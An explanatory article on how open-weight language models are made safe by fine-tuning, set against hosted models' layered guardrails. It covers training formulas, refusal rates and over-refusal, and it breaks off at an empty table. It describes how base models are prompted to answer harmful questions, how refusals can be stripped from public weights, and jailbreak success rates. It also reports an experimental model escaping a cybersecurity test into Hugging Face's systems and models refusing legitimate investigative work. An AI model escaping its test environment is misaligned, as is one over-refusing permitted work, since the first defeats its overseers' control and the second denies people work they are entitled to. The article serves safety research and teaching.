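# Making an open language model safe by fine-tuning, compared with relying on a hosted model's guardrails

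## What are base models, open-weight models and hosted models?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers build it in two stages, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and handle sensitive ones with care.

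A developer who wants a safe assistant can download a model, do some or all of the safety fine-tuning in-house, and run the result on machines of their choice. They can also pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a model that stays on the company's servers. The company has already tuned that model and can monitor how customers use it. Either approach can produce a system that refuses to help build a bomb, but the two differ in where the safeguards are and who can remove them.

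### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (billions of numbers, in a large model), so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

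loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token once it has the first. To write something new, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. No term in the formula stands for truth or decency. A vicious sentence that was likely to come next counts exactly as much as a kind one.

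This explains why base models can respond oddly to questions. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that a base model may respond to a question with another question, because questions often come in runs in its training text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, list other behaviours: repeating the question, adding background to it, or answering in a way people wouldn't much like. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, the model may give a decent answer, because plenty of web pages do. It may also produce nine more household questions, as if the first had opened a list. If the prompt also includes a sneering first reply, the text looks like a thread on an abusive forum, and the most likely continuation is more abuse.

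Making a base model conversational takes far less text than pretraining it. Šekrst gives the example of about 0.6 billion tokens of sample dialogue against 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, a ratio of roughly 1 to 6,700.

### Open weights and open source

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one "whose parameters are publicly available for download". Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. People often call these models "open source", which Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes as imprecise shorthand because developers usually don't release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the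 data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller releases exist, such as one from a public consortium in Switzerland that includes the model's weights, data and training code.

For safety work, it matters whether a model's training data is available. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test how it behaves, but without the data an outsider can rarely find out which part of the training caused that behavior. Šekrst wanted to trace where models' statements about themselves come from, and had to work with Pythia and OLMo 2, two small and unusually well-documented model families.

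A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, as Tse and colleagues point out, but no one can recall them once they are published.

Build Fast with AI's *Best Open Source AI Models August 2026* (2026) covers most of the open-weight models a developer would meet in late 2026. Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax come from China, and Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron come from the United States. The largest by parameter count is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of its top ten models by volume of text in August were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

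### One request, three set-ups

A developer can start from a raw base model, an open-weight model that its maker has already tuned, or a hosted model. A user might ask each one to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and gets the reader to hand over a password.

When a developer runs a raw base model on their own machine, there is no component to refuse requests. The output depends on the kind of page the request resembles. If the request is for a scam message, for example, the model could produce a leaflet warning about fraud, a list of similar requests, or the message itself, ready to send.

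An open-weight model that its maker has tuned will probably refuse the request. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are an example. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes post-training that taught them to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice. This is a model-level safeguard because the refusal comes from the weights, so every copy of the model has it. But if the model fails to refuse this request, the bank message goes straight to the user, and OpenAI never learns of it.

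Models that developers have already tuned vary widely in how they behave. *Refuse without Refusal*, a 2026 paper on how the wording of training refusals affects a model's behaviour, reports tests of several developers' tuned releases. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful test requests. The developers had not published their safety data, so the researchers could not work out why the models differed so much.

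A request to a hosted model may pass through a filter before it reaches the model, which has its own safety training, and a second filter may then check the answer. The provider can also link requests to an account and notice if that account sends many similar ones. Filters, account checks and monitoring are system-level safeguards, which means they lie outside the model's weights. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this kind of layering "defence-in-depth", where one safeguard can catch what another misses. In tests that the update describes, however, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

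Open-weight models can also have system-level safeguards. A company that puts gpt-oss behind its own website can add filters and keep logs, and its customers cannot switch them off. According to OpenAI's model card, some deployers will need to add such safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's own products. But these safeguards apply only to the copy the company runs. Anyone can download the same weights without the filters, and in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters "trivial" to disable for a user who holds the model.

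### Two error rates, and a third number

To compare these set-ups, researchers send a model a batch of test requests and count two kinds of error:

- harmful compliance rate = harmful requests carried out ÷ harmful requests sent
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined ÷ harmless requests sent

When someone is actively trying to defeat the safeguards, papers often call the harmful compliance rate the "attack success rate". It is easy to lower either this rate or the over-refusal rate if you ignore the other. For example, a program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

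Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, happens because those requests can look like harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process shares a verb with a question about murder. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model's probability of refusing three prompts during fine-tuning: one harmful, one that only sounded harmful and one ordinary. Over-refusal began early. The paper attributes this to training examples that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, because each one also raises the chance of refusing any other prompt that the model represents in a similar way. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples of over-refusal from SafeLM, a model whose makers included safety material in its pretraining. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and it would not design a diaper advertisement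 because the product was for children.

A refusal can do damage. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to process some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

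Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts can mislead even when taken together, because they don't measure the quality of the replies. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested a model in Hausa with 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. They call it a base model, but it was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned. It refused every harmful prompt and only 9.6% of the harmless ones, but it often failed to engage with the Hausa at all. Google's Gemini, which graded the replies, rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. On harmless prompts, the Qwen model's helpfulness score was only 25.6%, with half credit for partial answers.

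Fine-tuning on 3,000 human-corrected examples improved the wording of the refusals but raised over-refusal to 40.5% and lowered helpfulness to 18%. The harmful compliance rate was 0% for all five versions that the researchers tested, so it could not distinguish a careful model from one that could barely use the language. A safety test therefore also needs to measure how good the answers are.

### Why clumsiness does not protect a base model

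The Hausa result might suggest that a base model that follows instructions poorly can't do much harm. This was a common assumption in 2024, and Wang and colleagues tested it. They gave five base models from 2023, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, 240 harmful questions across eight areas such as fraud, malware and physical harm. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail.

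When asked directly, the base models averaged between 2.24 and 3.13, and their answers were often on topic but nearly always shallow. With a suitably prepared prompt, and without further training, the same models averaged 3.80 to 4.30. Tuned chat versions of these models, which the researchers had deliberately retrained to be harmful, scored 2.96 to 3.93.

Those averages make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because clarity and accuracy make up two fifths of the score, and a clear, accurate refusal earns full marks on both. With a different fixed prompt, meant to make a base model act like a well-behaved assistant, the largest model still averaged 3.29, although it scored only 1.22 for relevance, which means that it almost never did what the harmful question asked. Relevance is the better measure, and it still supports the finding. The base models with the prepared prompt scored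 4.22 to 4.44 for relevance, compared with 3.14 to 4.34 for the deliberately harmful models.

Both prompts worked because a base model infers from the text in its prompt what kind of document it is continuing, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The model had already acquired the knowledge in pretraining and lacked only the tendency to answer. That barrier is much easier to overcome than the one in the Hausa experiment, where the model's command of the language was inadequate.

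Newer measurements are scarce and use different scales. *Beyond Safe Data* reports a harmful compliance rate of 9.89% for an ordinary base model on a test of text completions. Two versions with safety reflections mixed into their pretraining text scored 2.92% and 1.01%. The test used research models and counted harmful completions without grading how useful they would be for causing harm, so the low baseline does not overturn the 2024 result. The differences do suggest that pretraining data can substantially change a base model's behavior.

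### Base models that have read chatbots

Some base models refuse harmful requests without any safety fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base models Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and Meta's first LLaMA. On average, the base models refused 48% and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The 48% is a rough figure, because the researchers counted replies that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals, and they warn that small edits to a prompt can shift a base model's rate considerably.

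One likely cause is that chatbot output has leaked into the training text. Web pages collected since late 2022 contain many ChatGPT conversations, including refusals. Šekrst found assistant transcripts in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, while Pythia's text dates from before such transcripts were common. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares one of OpenAI's older base models to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. Developers also add such material on purpose. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Alibaba lists instruction data as part of Qwen2's pretraining data, and *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses.

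Leakage cannot fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests even though its training text predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike a chat model's long, moralising ones. In a later check, reported in the discussion under the post, Pythia refused 13% of the requests. It refused all of them when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals amounted to saying that it did not understand. A base model can also imitate people in ordinary writing who turn down harmful requests.

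The label "base" on a 2026 model shows at what stage its developer stopped training, but reveals little about how much assistant-like text the model was trained on before then. Anyone who plans to do the safety fine-tuning themselves therefore has to measure the model's starting behaviour first.

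## How is a base model fine-tuned to be safe?

Some base models refuse about half of the harmful requests they receive, but no one chose which ones. In safety fine-tuning, a team decides what the model should refuse and writes it down. The team collects prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, and prepares a good response to each. It trains the model to imitate those responses, then to prefer them to worse ones. Many teams add reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's own responses. Finally, the team measures how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and usually goes back to fix the training data.

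*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) traces the core of this sequence to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which combined instruction training with preference training. It also points out that the makers of most successful models publish little about their post-training. The clearest view of post-training therefore comes from a few projects that release their data and settings.

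### Writing the policy and collecting prompts

A policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should answer with care and those it should decline. A request for a nerve agent recipe is easy to place, but a nurse's question about the fatal dose of a painkiller or a novelist's request for a convincing ransom note is harder. If the policy leaves such cases open, the people or models that label the examples will handle them inconsistently, and so will the trained model.

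*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, the latest models from the Swiss public consortium. Before release, the team checked by hand whether the models would help with weapons of mass destruction, insurgency, influence campaigns, sexual abuse, hacking, disinformation, harmful health advice and defamation of private individuals.

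Training only on harmful prompts would teach a model to refuse prompts because they contain alarming words, so the training set also needs harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, includes several kinds. Some use a word with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), a figure of speech ("kill time") or a harmless target ("kill weeds in my garden"). Others ask nonsensical questions about discrimination, such as why black olives are weaker than men.

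The form of the training prompts matters too. "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" ask for the same thing. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained some models to refuse harmful questions and others to refuse the same requests rewritten as instructions. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A model trained without safety examples would disagree with a prejudiced claim when asked for its opinion, but write an argument for the claim when told to. A good prompt set therefore includes questions, instructions and requests for opinions. It also needs several languages, because refusals learned in English may not carry over to others.

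### Writing the answers

Each prompt needs a good answer for the model to imitate. For the fake bank message in the previous section, that might be a short refusal with an offer to explain how to recognise such messages. Writing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so open projects usually have another model write them. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 harmful questions from a public Anthropic collection, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals, and reviewed the replies themselves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. DeepSeek R1 wrote the safety answers for the family's reasoning models, along with the reasoning that led to each answer.

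Ready-made safety data needs checking. Xu and colleagues started with a public dataset, Llama-Nemotron Safety, and found that it contained refusals of harmless prompts and occasional harmful answers to dangerous ones. They had a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss write new answers and a large Qwen model verify them.

Older collections could be worse. Anthropic had warned against training chatbots directly on its early conversations about harmful topics, but some developers did so. In one of those conversations, the assistant answered a question about robbing a convenience store by saying it was "not familiar with" stealing from them. When Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7b-chat, whose training mix included this material, the model had learned to feign confusion and often answered clearly worded harmful requests with "I'm not sure what you're asking."

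A model fine-tuned on another model's answers also learns to respond as that model does. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, refused to explain how to kill someone because it was trained on ChatGPT conversations that included refusals. Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out examples that mentioned other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. A team that uses another company's model to write its refusals adopts much of that company's policy, even if its own written policy differs.

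### Supervised fine-tuning

The first round of training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, applied to the prepared answers. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where π(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the answer's second token once it has the prompt and the first token. The prompt's own tokens usually don't count, since the model has to learn how to reply and has no need to learn how people phrase requests.

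Suppose a good answer to a harmful request is "I can't help with that." If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.91 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. The base model could already predict the rest of the sentence fairly well once it had the first token, which is one reason fine-tuning can be shallow, changing mainly the first few tokens.

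As in pretraining, the training formula is applied to all text in the same way, so the examples alone determine which requests the model treats as harmful.

### What a few hundred examples did in 2023

When Meta's first LLaMA models came out in 2023, hobbyists and researchers quickly fine-tuned them to follow instructions, often with no safety data. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know how unsafe such models were and how little it would take to make them safer. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon 7B, on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

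They tested the results on seven sets of prompts.

| Test set | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 | Instructions to do harm, such as listing illegal ways to make money |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to produce hate speech |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Loaded instructions on subjects such as vaccination and immigration |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Dangerous everyday advice, with matching safe versions |
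| Q-Harm | 100 | Harmful questions |
| XSTest (early version) | 50 | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
| I-Alpaca | 50 | Ordinary instructions kept out of training |

Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Guanaco, a similar model whose training conversations included some refusals, gave unsafe answers to 24. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000, or between 2% and 5% of the training mix, reduced it substantially. The paper's headline figure is 3%.

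The safety examples barely reduced the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, the model scored 77.16% without them and 77.09% with 2,000 of them. When its answers were compared for quality with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate went from 30% to 33%, which is within the range of random variation.

But with 2,000 safety examples, the model also responded over-cautiously to more than half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. With a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, but the rate rose as the researchers added safety examples. They suspected that the training set had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* later described a mechanism that is consistent with this, in which refusals spread to similar-looking prompts.

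The harmfulness scores call for some caution because they came mainly from a grading model trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour. It rated good answers to ordinary prompts as harmful. The researchers trained a second grading model with 2,000 helpful examples added. This fixed the problem, and the new scores showed the same overall pattern. The researchers tested only direct requests and expected that skilled attackers would still find jailbreaks.

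Models trained without safety data are still unsafe. Ettinger and colleagues ran their own safety tests on OpenThinker3-7B, an open model trained only on mathematics, code and science problems. It scored 31.6 out of 100, while their reasoning model of the same size scored 70.7.

### Training on preferences

In supervised fine-tuning the model sees only good answers. Preference training shows it a pair of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and widens the gap between them. The usual method in open recipes is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. Its loss for a single pair is

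loss = −log σ( β × [ (log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − (log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference model is a frozen copy, taken before this stage began.
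- β is a positive number that sets how much a given change in probability counts.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻.

The expression inside σ is the margin. It measures how much more the model favours the good answer over the bad one than it did at the start.

Take a harmful prompt, with a refusal as the preferred answer and a set of working instructions as the rejected one. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, the preference probability is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the model has raised the log-probability of the refusal by 2, which makes it about seven times as likely as before. It has lowered that of the harmful answer by 3, which makes it about twenty times less likely. With β = 0.1,

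margin = 0.1 × [2 − (−3)] = 0.5

preference probability = σ(0.5) = 0.62

loss = −log 0.62 = 0.474

Each further update is scaled by β times the probability the model still gives to the wrong ranking of the two responses, so this factor has fallen from 0.05 to 0.038. A larger β would make the training settle sooner. If β were 0.5, the same changes in probability would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, leaving little loss to reduce by moving the model further from the reference.

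DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the refusal's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the harmful answer's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5. DPO can therefore make a bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely, and the lost probability goes to an answer that appears in no training pair. This is one reason teams inspect what a model writes as well as its loss.

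For a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, the preferred and rejected responses are reversed. If the prompt asks how to kill weeds, the preferred response is gardening advice and the rejected one is a refusal. Preference training is better suited to correcting over-refusal than supervised fine-tuning, which has no direct way to mark an unnecessary refusal as wrong.

The results of preference tuning depend on how the preferred answers are chosen. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Further supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered the average score on ten ability tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. But this rule selects for competence, and the larger model's answer to a harmful prompt may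 not be the safer one.

Xu and colleagues collected answers from 24 models and had a judge model score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. They also used an online version of DPO, in which the model in training wrote several new answers to each prompt (12 for the smaller Apertus model) and a judge picked the best and worst based on helpfulness alone.

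### Reinforcement learning

Online DPO already comes close to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many recent recipes build on a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use,

advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of its group

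Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. For example, suppose a model gives four answers to a harmful prompt. A grader gives 0.9 to a refusal that offers a safe alternative, 0.6 to a curt refusal, 0.1 to a partly harmful answer and 0 to a fully harmful one. The average is 0.4, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The model learns to refuse, and to prefer refusals that offer a safe alternative over curt ones.

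If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups to save computing time. In safety training, plainly harmful prompts soon stop being useful because the model refuses them every time. Most of the training signal then comes from prompts near the policy's boundary, where the model's answers still vary.

The grader needs as much care as the policy, and it has to reward useful answers to harmless prompts, or the model will learn to refuse everything. In practice, most of the rewards in open recipes are unrelated to safety. Lambert and colleagues introduced a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model only when a program can verify its answer, for example by checking the result of a mathematics problem. The later Olmo and Apertus projects use the same idea, and Olmo adds a judge model that rates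 ordinary conversation. None of the categories in either project's reinforcement learning data is specifically for safety.

### How three open recipes compare

Lambert and colleagues made Tülu 3 by training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Averaged over six safety tests, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.5, compared with 75.2 for Meta's own tuned version. At 70 billion parameters, the scores were 88.3 and 76.5. An outside group with a good training recipe could thus do better on safety than the company that built the base model, at least on tests the group had chosen.

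Olmo 3 reused Tülu 3's safety prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 86,000 of the 2.25 million supervised examples concerned safety, just under 4%. In the DPO stage, the share was about 6%. The project published the model's safety score after each stage, as Lambert and colleagues had done for the largest Tülu 3 model. A higher score means a safer model, but the two projects' scores are not directly comparable.

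| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 405 billion parameters | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 (83.6 after a longer run) |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32 billion | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The two models that answer directly, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.1 Instruct, got nearly all of their safety from supervised fine-tuning. DPO then lowered their combined safety scores by two or three points, which is plausible because Olmo's preference pairs mostly reward ability. The combined score doesn't show whether the models became slightly more harmful or slightly more likely to refuse.

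The Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, started with much lower safety scores and improved at every stage. The largest gain was surprising because it came from training meant mainly to improve reasoning. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose by almost 15 points. This may be because some of the conversation prompts came from Tülu 3's training mix, which contained safety prompts, and the judge gave higher scores to careful replies to them.

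About 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples in Apertus 1.5's supervised stage, or 0.4%, are refusal-style safety samples, roughly a ninth of Olmo's share. Xu and colleagues intended the later alignment stages to supply most of the safety behaviour. They report that preference training (DPO) "carries most of the safety movement", but their figures are more mixed. On ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 73.3 during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, and then to 81.9 with DPO. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it gained 4.5 points from reinforcement learning and 0.4 from DPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model's BBQ score, which gained 12.4 points from DPO, fits the description well.

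Neither test measures whether a model refuses to help with a crime, so they provide little evidence about harmful compliance. The report gives clearer evidence on over-refusal. In both Apertus models, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose sharply through the alignment stages. The judge in online DPO was scoring helpfulness, but it was itself a safety-tuned model and may have rated a refusal as the most helpful response to anything that sounded dangerous.

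The three projects don't show how much safety data a model needs, because they differ in base model, size and tests. They suggest that adding it early does little harm to a model's overall ability. When Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a mix of 100,000 reasoning problems, the average over nine ability tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from conversation quality, though a coding score fell by almost four points.

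### Training on principles and reasons

A model fine-tuned on example refusals has to learn the reasons for them from the examples alone. If its developers want it to give lock-picking instructions to locksmiths but not to burglars, it may learn a crude rule about vocabulary instead of the reason for the distinction. Another approach is to train the model on the principles themselves. In constitutional AI, a version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles.

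Apertus has a published charter of values, and Xu and colleagues trained the smaller model on it in a final stage. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A judge model reads the answer together with the charter, and writes comments on how to bring the answer closer to it.
3. The software adds these comments to the prompt and computes how likely the model now finds each token of its original answer. Tokens that conflict with the comments become less likely.
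4. Training moves the model towards these new probabilities, but with only the original prompt in view.

The model learns to behave as if it had already received the criticism. No one has to write an ideal answer, and an unnecessary refusal is as easy to criticize as a harmful reply.

This small stage used 8,354 safety prompts and 117 training steps, and raised the model's score on a test of agreement with the charter from 56.8 to 66.7. Scores on one mathematics test fell by about three points. The team had also tried letting the model criticise itself, which produced closer agreement with the charter than the outside judge did (a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%) but lowered mathematics scores more. The team released the 70-billion-parameter model without this stage because the model had become much worse at mathematics with it. Xu and colleagues later traced the problem to mismatched software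 settings, and after the fix the gain in charter agreement was a modest 2.4%.

Principles are appealing because they can cover requests for which nobody wrote an example, but the evidence so far is thin. A high score from a judge model for agreement with a charter doesn't show that a model rarely complies with harmful requests. Apertus's over-refusal also rose during the part of training that included the charter stage.

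Olmo's reasoning models were trained on safety examples that included a written train of thought before each answer. They scored about 65 after supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct model scored 92, though the two versions differed in more than the reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues also tested one Qwen model, which scored 81.6 with reasoning switched off and 69.0 with it on. These results suggest that reasoning about a request doesn't automatically make a model handle it more safely.

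### Testing, and what the work demands of a small team

After each stage, a team needs to test the model on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. It also needs to hold back some tests while it makes decisions, or it will gradually tune the model to the tests. Lambert and colleagues held back unseen tests for every skill except safety, which makes their safety averages less convincing than their other results. Xu and colleagues consulted only three safety-related tests during alignment and kept the rest as a check. They measured compliance with harmful requests using HarmBench, a public test, with both direct requests and jailbreaks written by people.

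Public tests miss the rare failures that matter most, so the Apertus team also carried out a manual review that could block the release, and gave outside testers early access. This access included copies of the models with the refusals removed, since anyone can make such a copy once the weights are public.

Computing power is unlikely to stop a small team from fine-tuning a model for safety. Bianchi and colleagues trained each of their models on two workstation graphics cards. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. With their settings, they trained about 2 million numbers, compared with nearly 7 billion in the full model.

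A complete modern recipe costs far more, though little of the money goes to safety. Building the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which costs $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. At the same price, the trial runs for supervised fine-tuning would cost roughly $74,000, and the later extension of reinforcement learning about $226,000. Apertus's charter stage took two hours on 128 processors, or about $500 at that price. A team that starts from a capable open-weight model and changes only its safety behaviour can stay near the lower end of this range.

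Preparing the data takes more effort. A few hundred to a few thousand safety examples may be enough, but someone has to write the safety policy, find harmless questions from the team's own field that resemble harmful ones, and read the generated answers. A pharmacy's assistant needs examples of harmless questions about overdoses, and a security firm's assistant needs examples of harmless questions about malware. General datasets contain few of either.

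Small teams are most likely to fall short on testing. The Olmo project spent 10% to 20% of its computing budget on evaluation while developing its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Small test sets are also falsely reassuring. If a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts in a test, it could still comply with around 3% of harmful requests, or 30,000 in a million. If it refuses 6 of 50 harmless prompts, its true over-refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. With 60 refusals out of 500, the range narrows to roughly 9% to 15%.

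The team also has to repeat these tests every time it changes the model. Further training can undo part of the safety work even when the data is harmless, such as the team's own customer-service conversations.

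## What does safety fine-tuning leave unchanged inside the model?

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and later training on harmless data can weaken this tendency. A possible explanation is that safety fine-tuning mostly changes which behaviours a model shows and leaves in place what it learned in pretraining. If so, a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent still has the chemistry in its weights.

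### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Critics replied that many tasks need far more training before performance levels off, but the dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge".

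Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the claim into a measurement:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model's weights and reaches a target score

The program has to contain any training data, extra weights or prompts it needs. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise take a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for programs as short as possible. For three open models, including two sizes of Olmo 3, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong results on some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction-following. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

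Post-training made abilities the model already had much easier to reach. Starting from pretrained weights alone, reaching the best scores could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude.

None of those tasks involved refusing. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) comes closer by testing cultural questions, some of them sensitive. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals of sensitive questions rose through the stages of post-training, while accuracy on the questions it did answer improved. The paper calls this "gating rather than erasure". But accuracy could have risen simply because the model refused questions it would have got wrong.

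Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes could distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training helped with true and false statements containing negations. Several base models answered badly on these, although probes could separate true from false almost perfectly, and the tuned versions answered well. In both cases, the information was present in the models before and after post-training, which changed how they used it in their answers.

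### The safety gap in Llama 3

If refusals only hide a model's knowledge, removing them should leave that knowledge intact. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, tested this by comparing Llama 3 models of five sizes with copies whose refusals had been removed.

Each model answered multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Its answer was taken to be the letter to which it assigned the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse could not lower the score. The models also received 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons, and a grading model checked whether they complied. Multiplying accuracy by the compliance rate gives a rough estimate of the dangerous capability a user could access.

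These are the results for one removal method that the researchers applied at every size:

| Parameters | Accuracy, released | Accuracy, altered | Compliance, released | Compliance, altered | Product, released | Product, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
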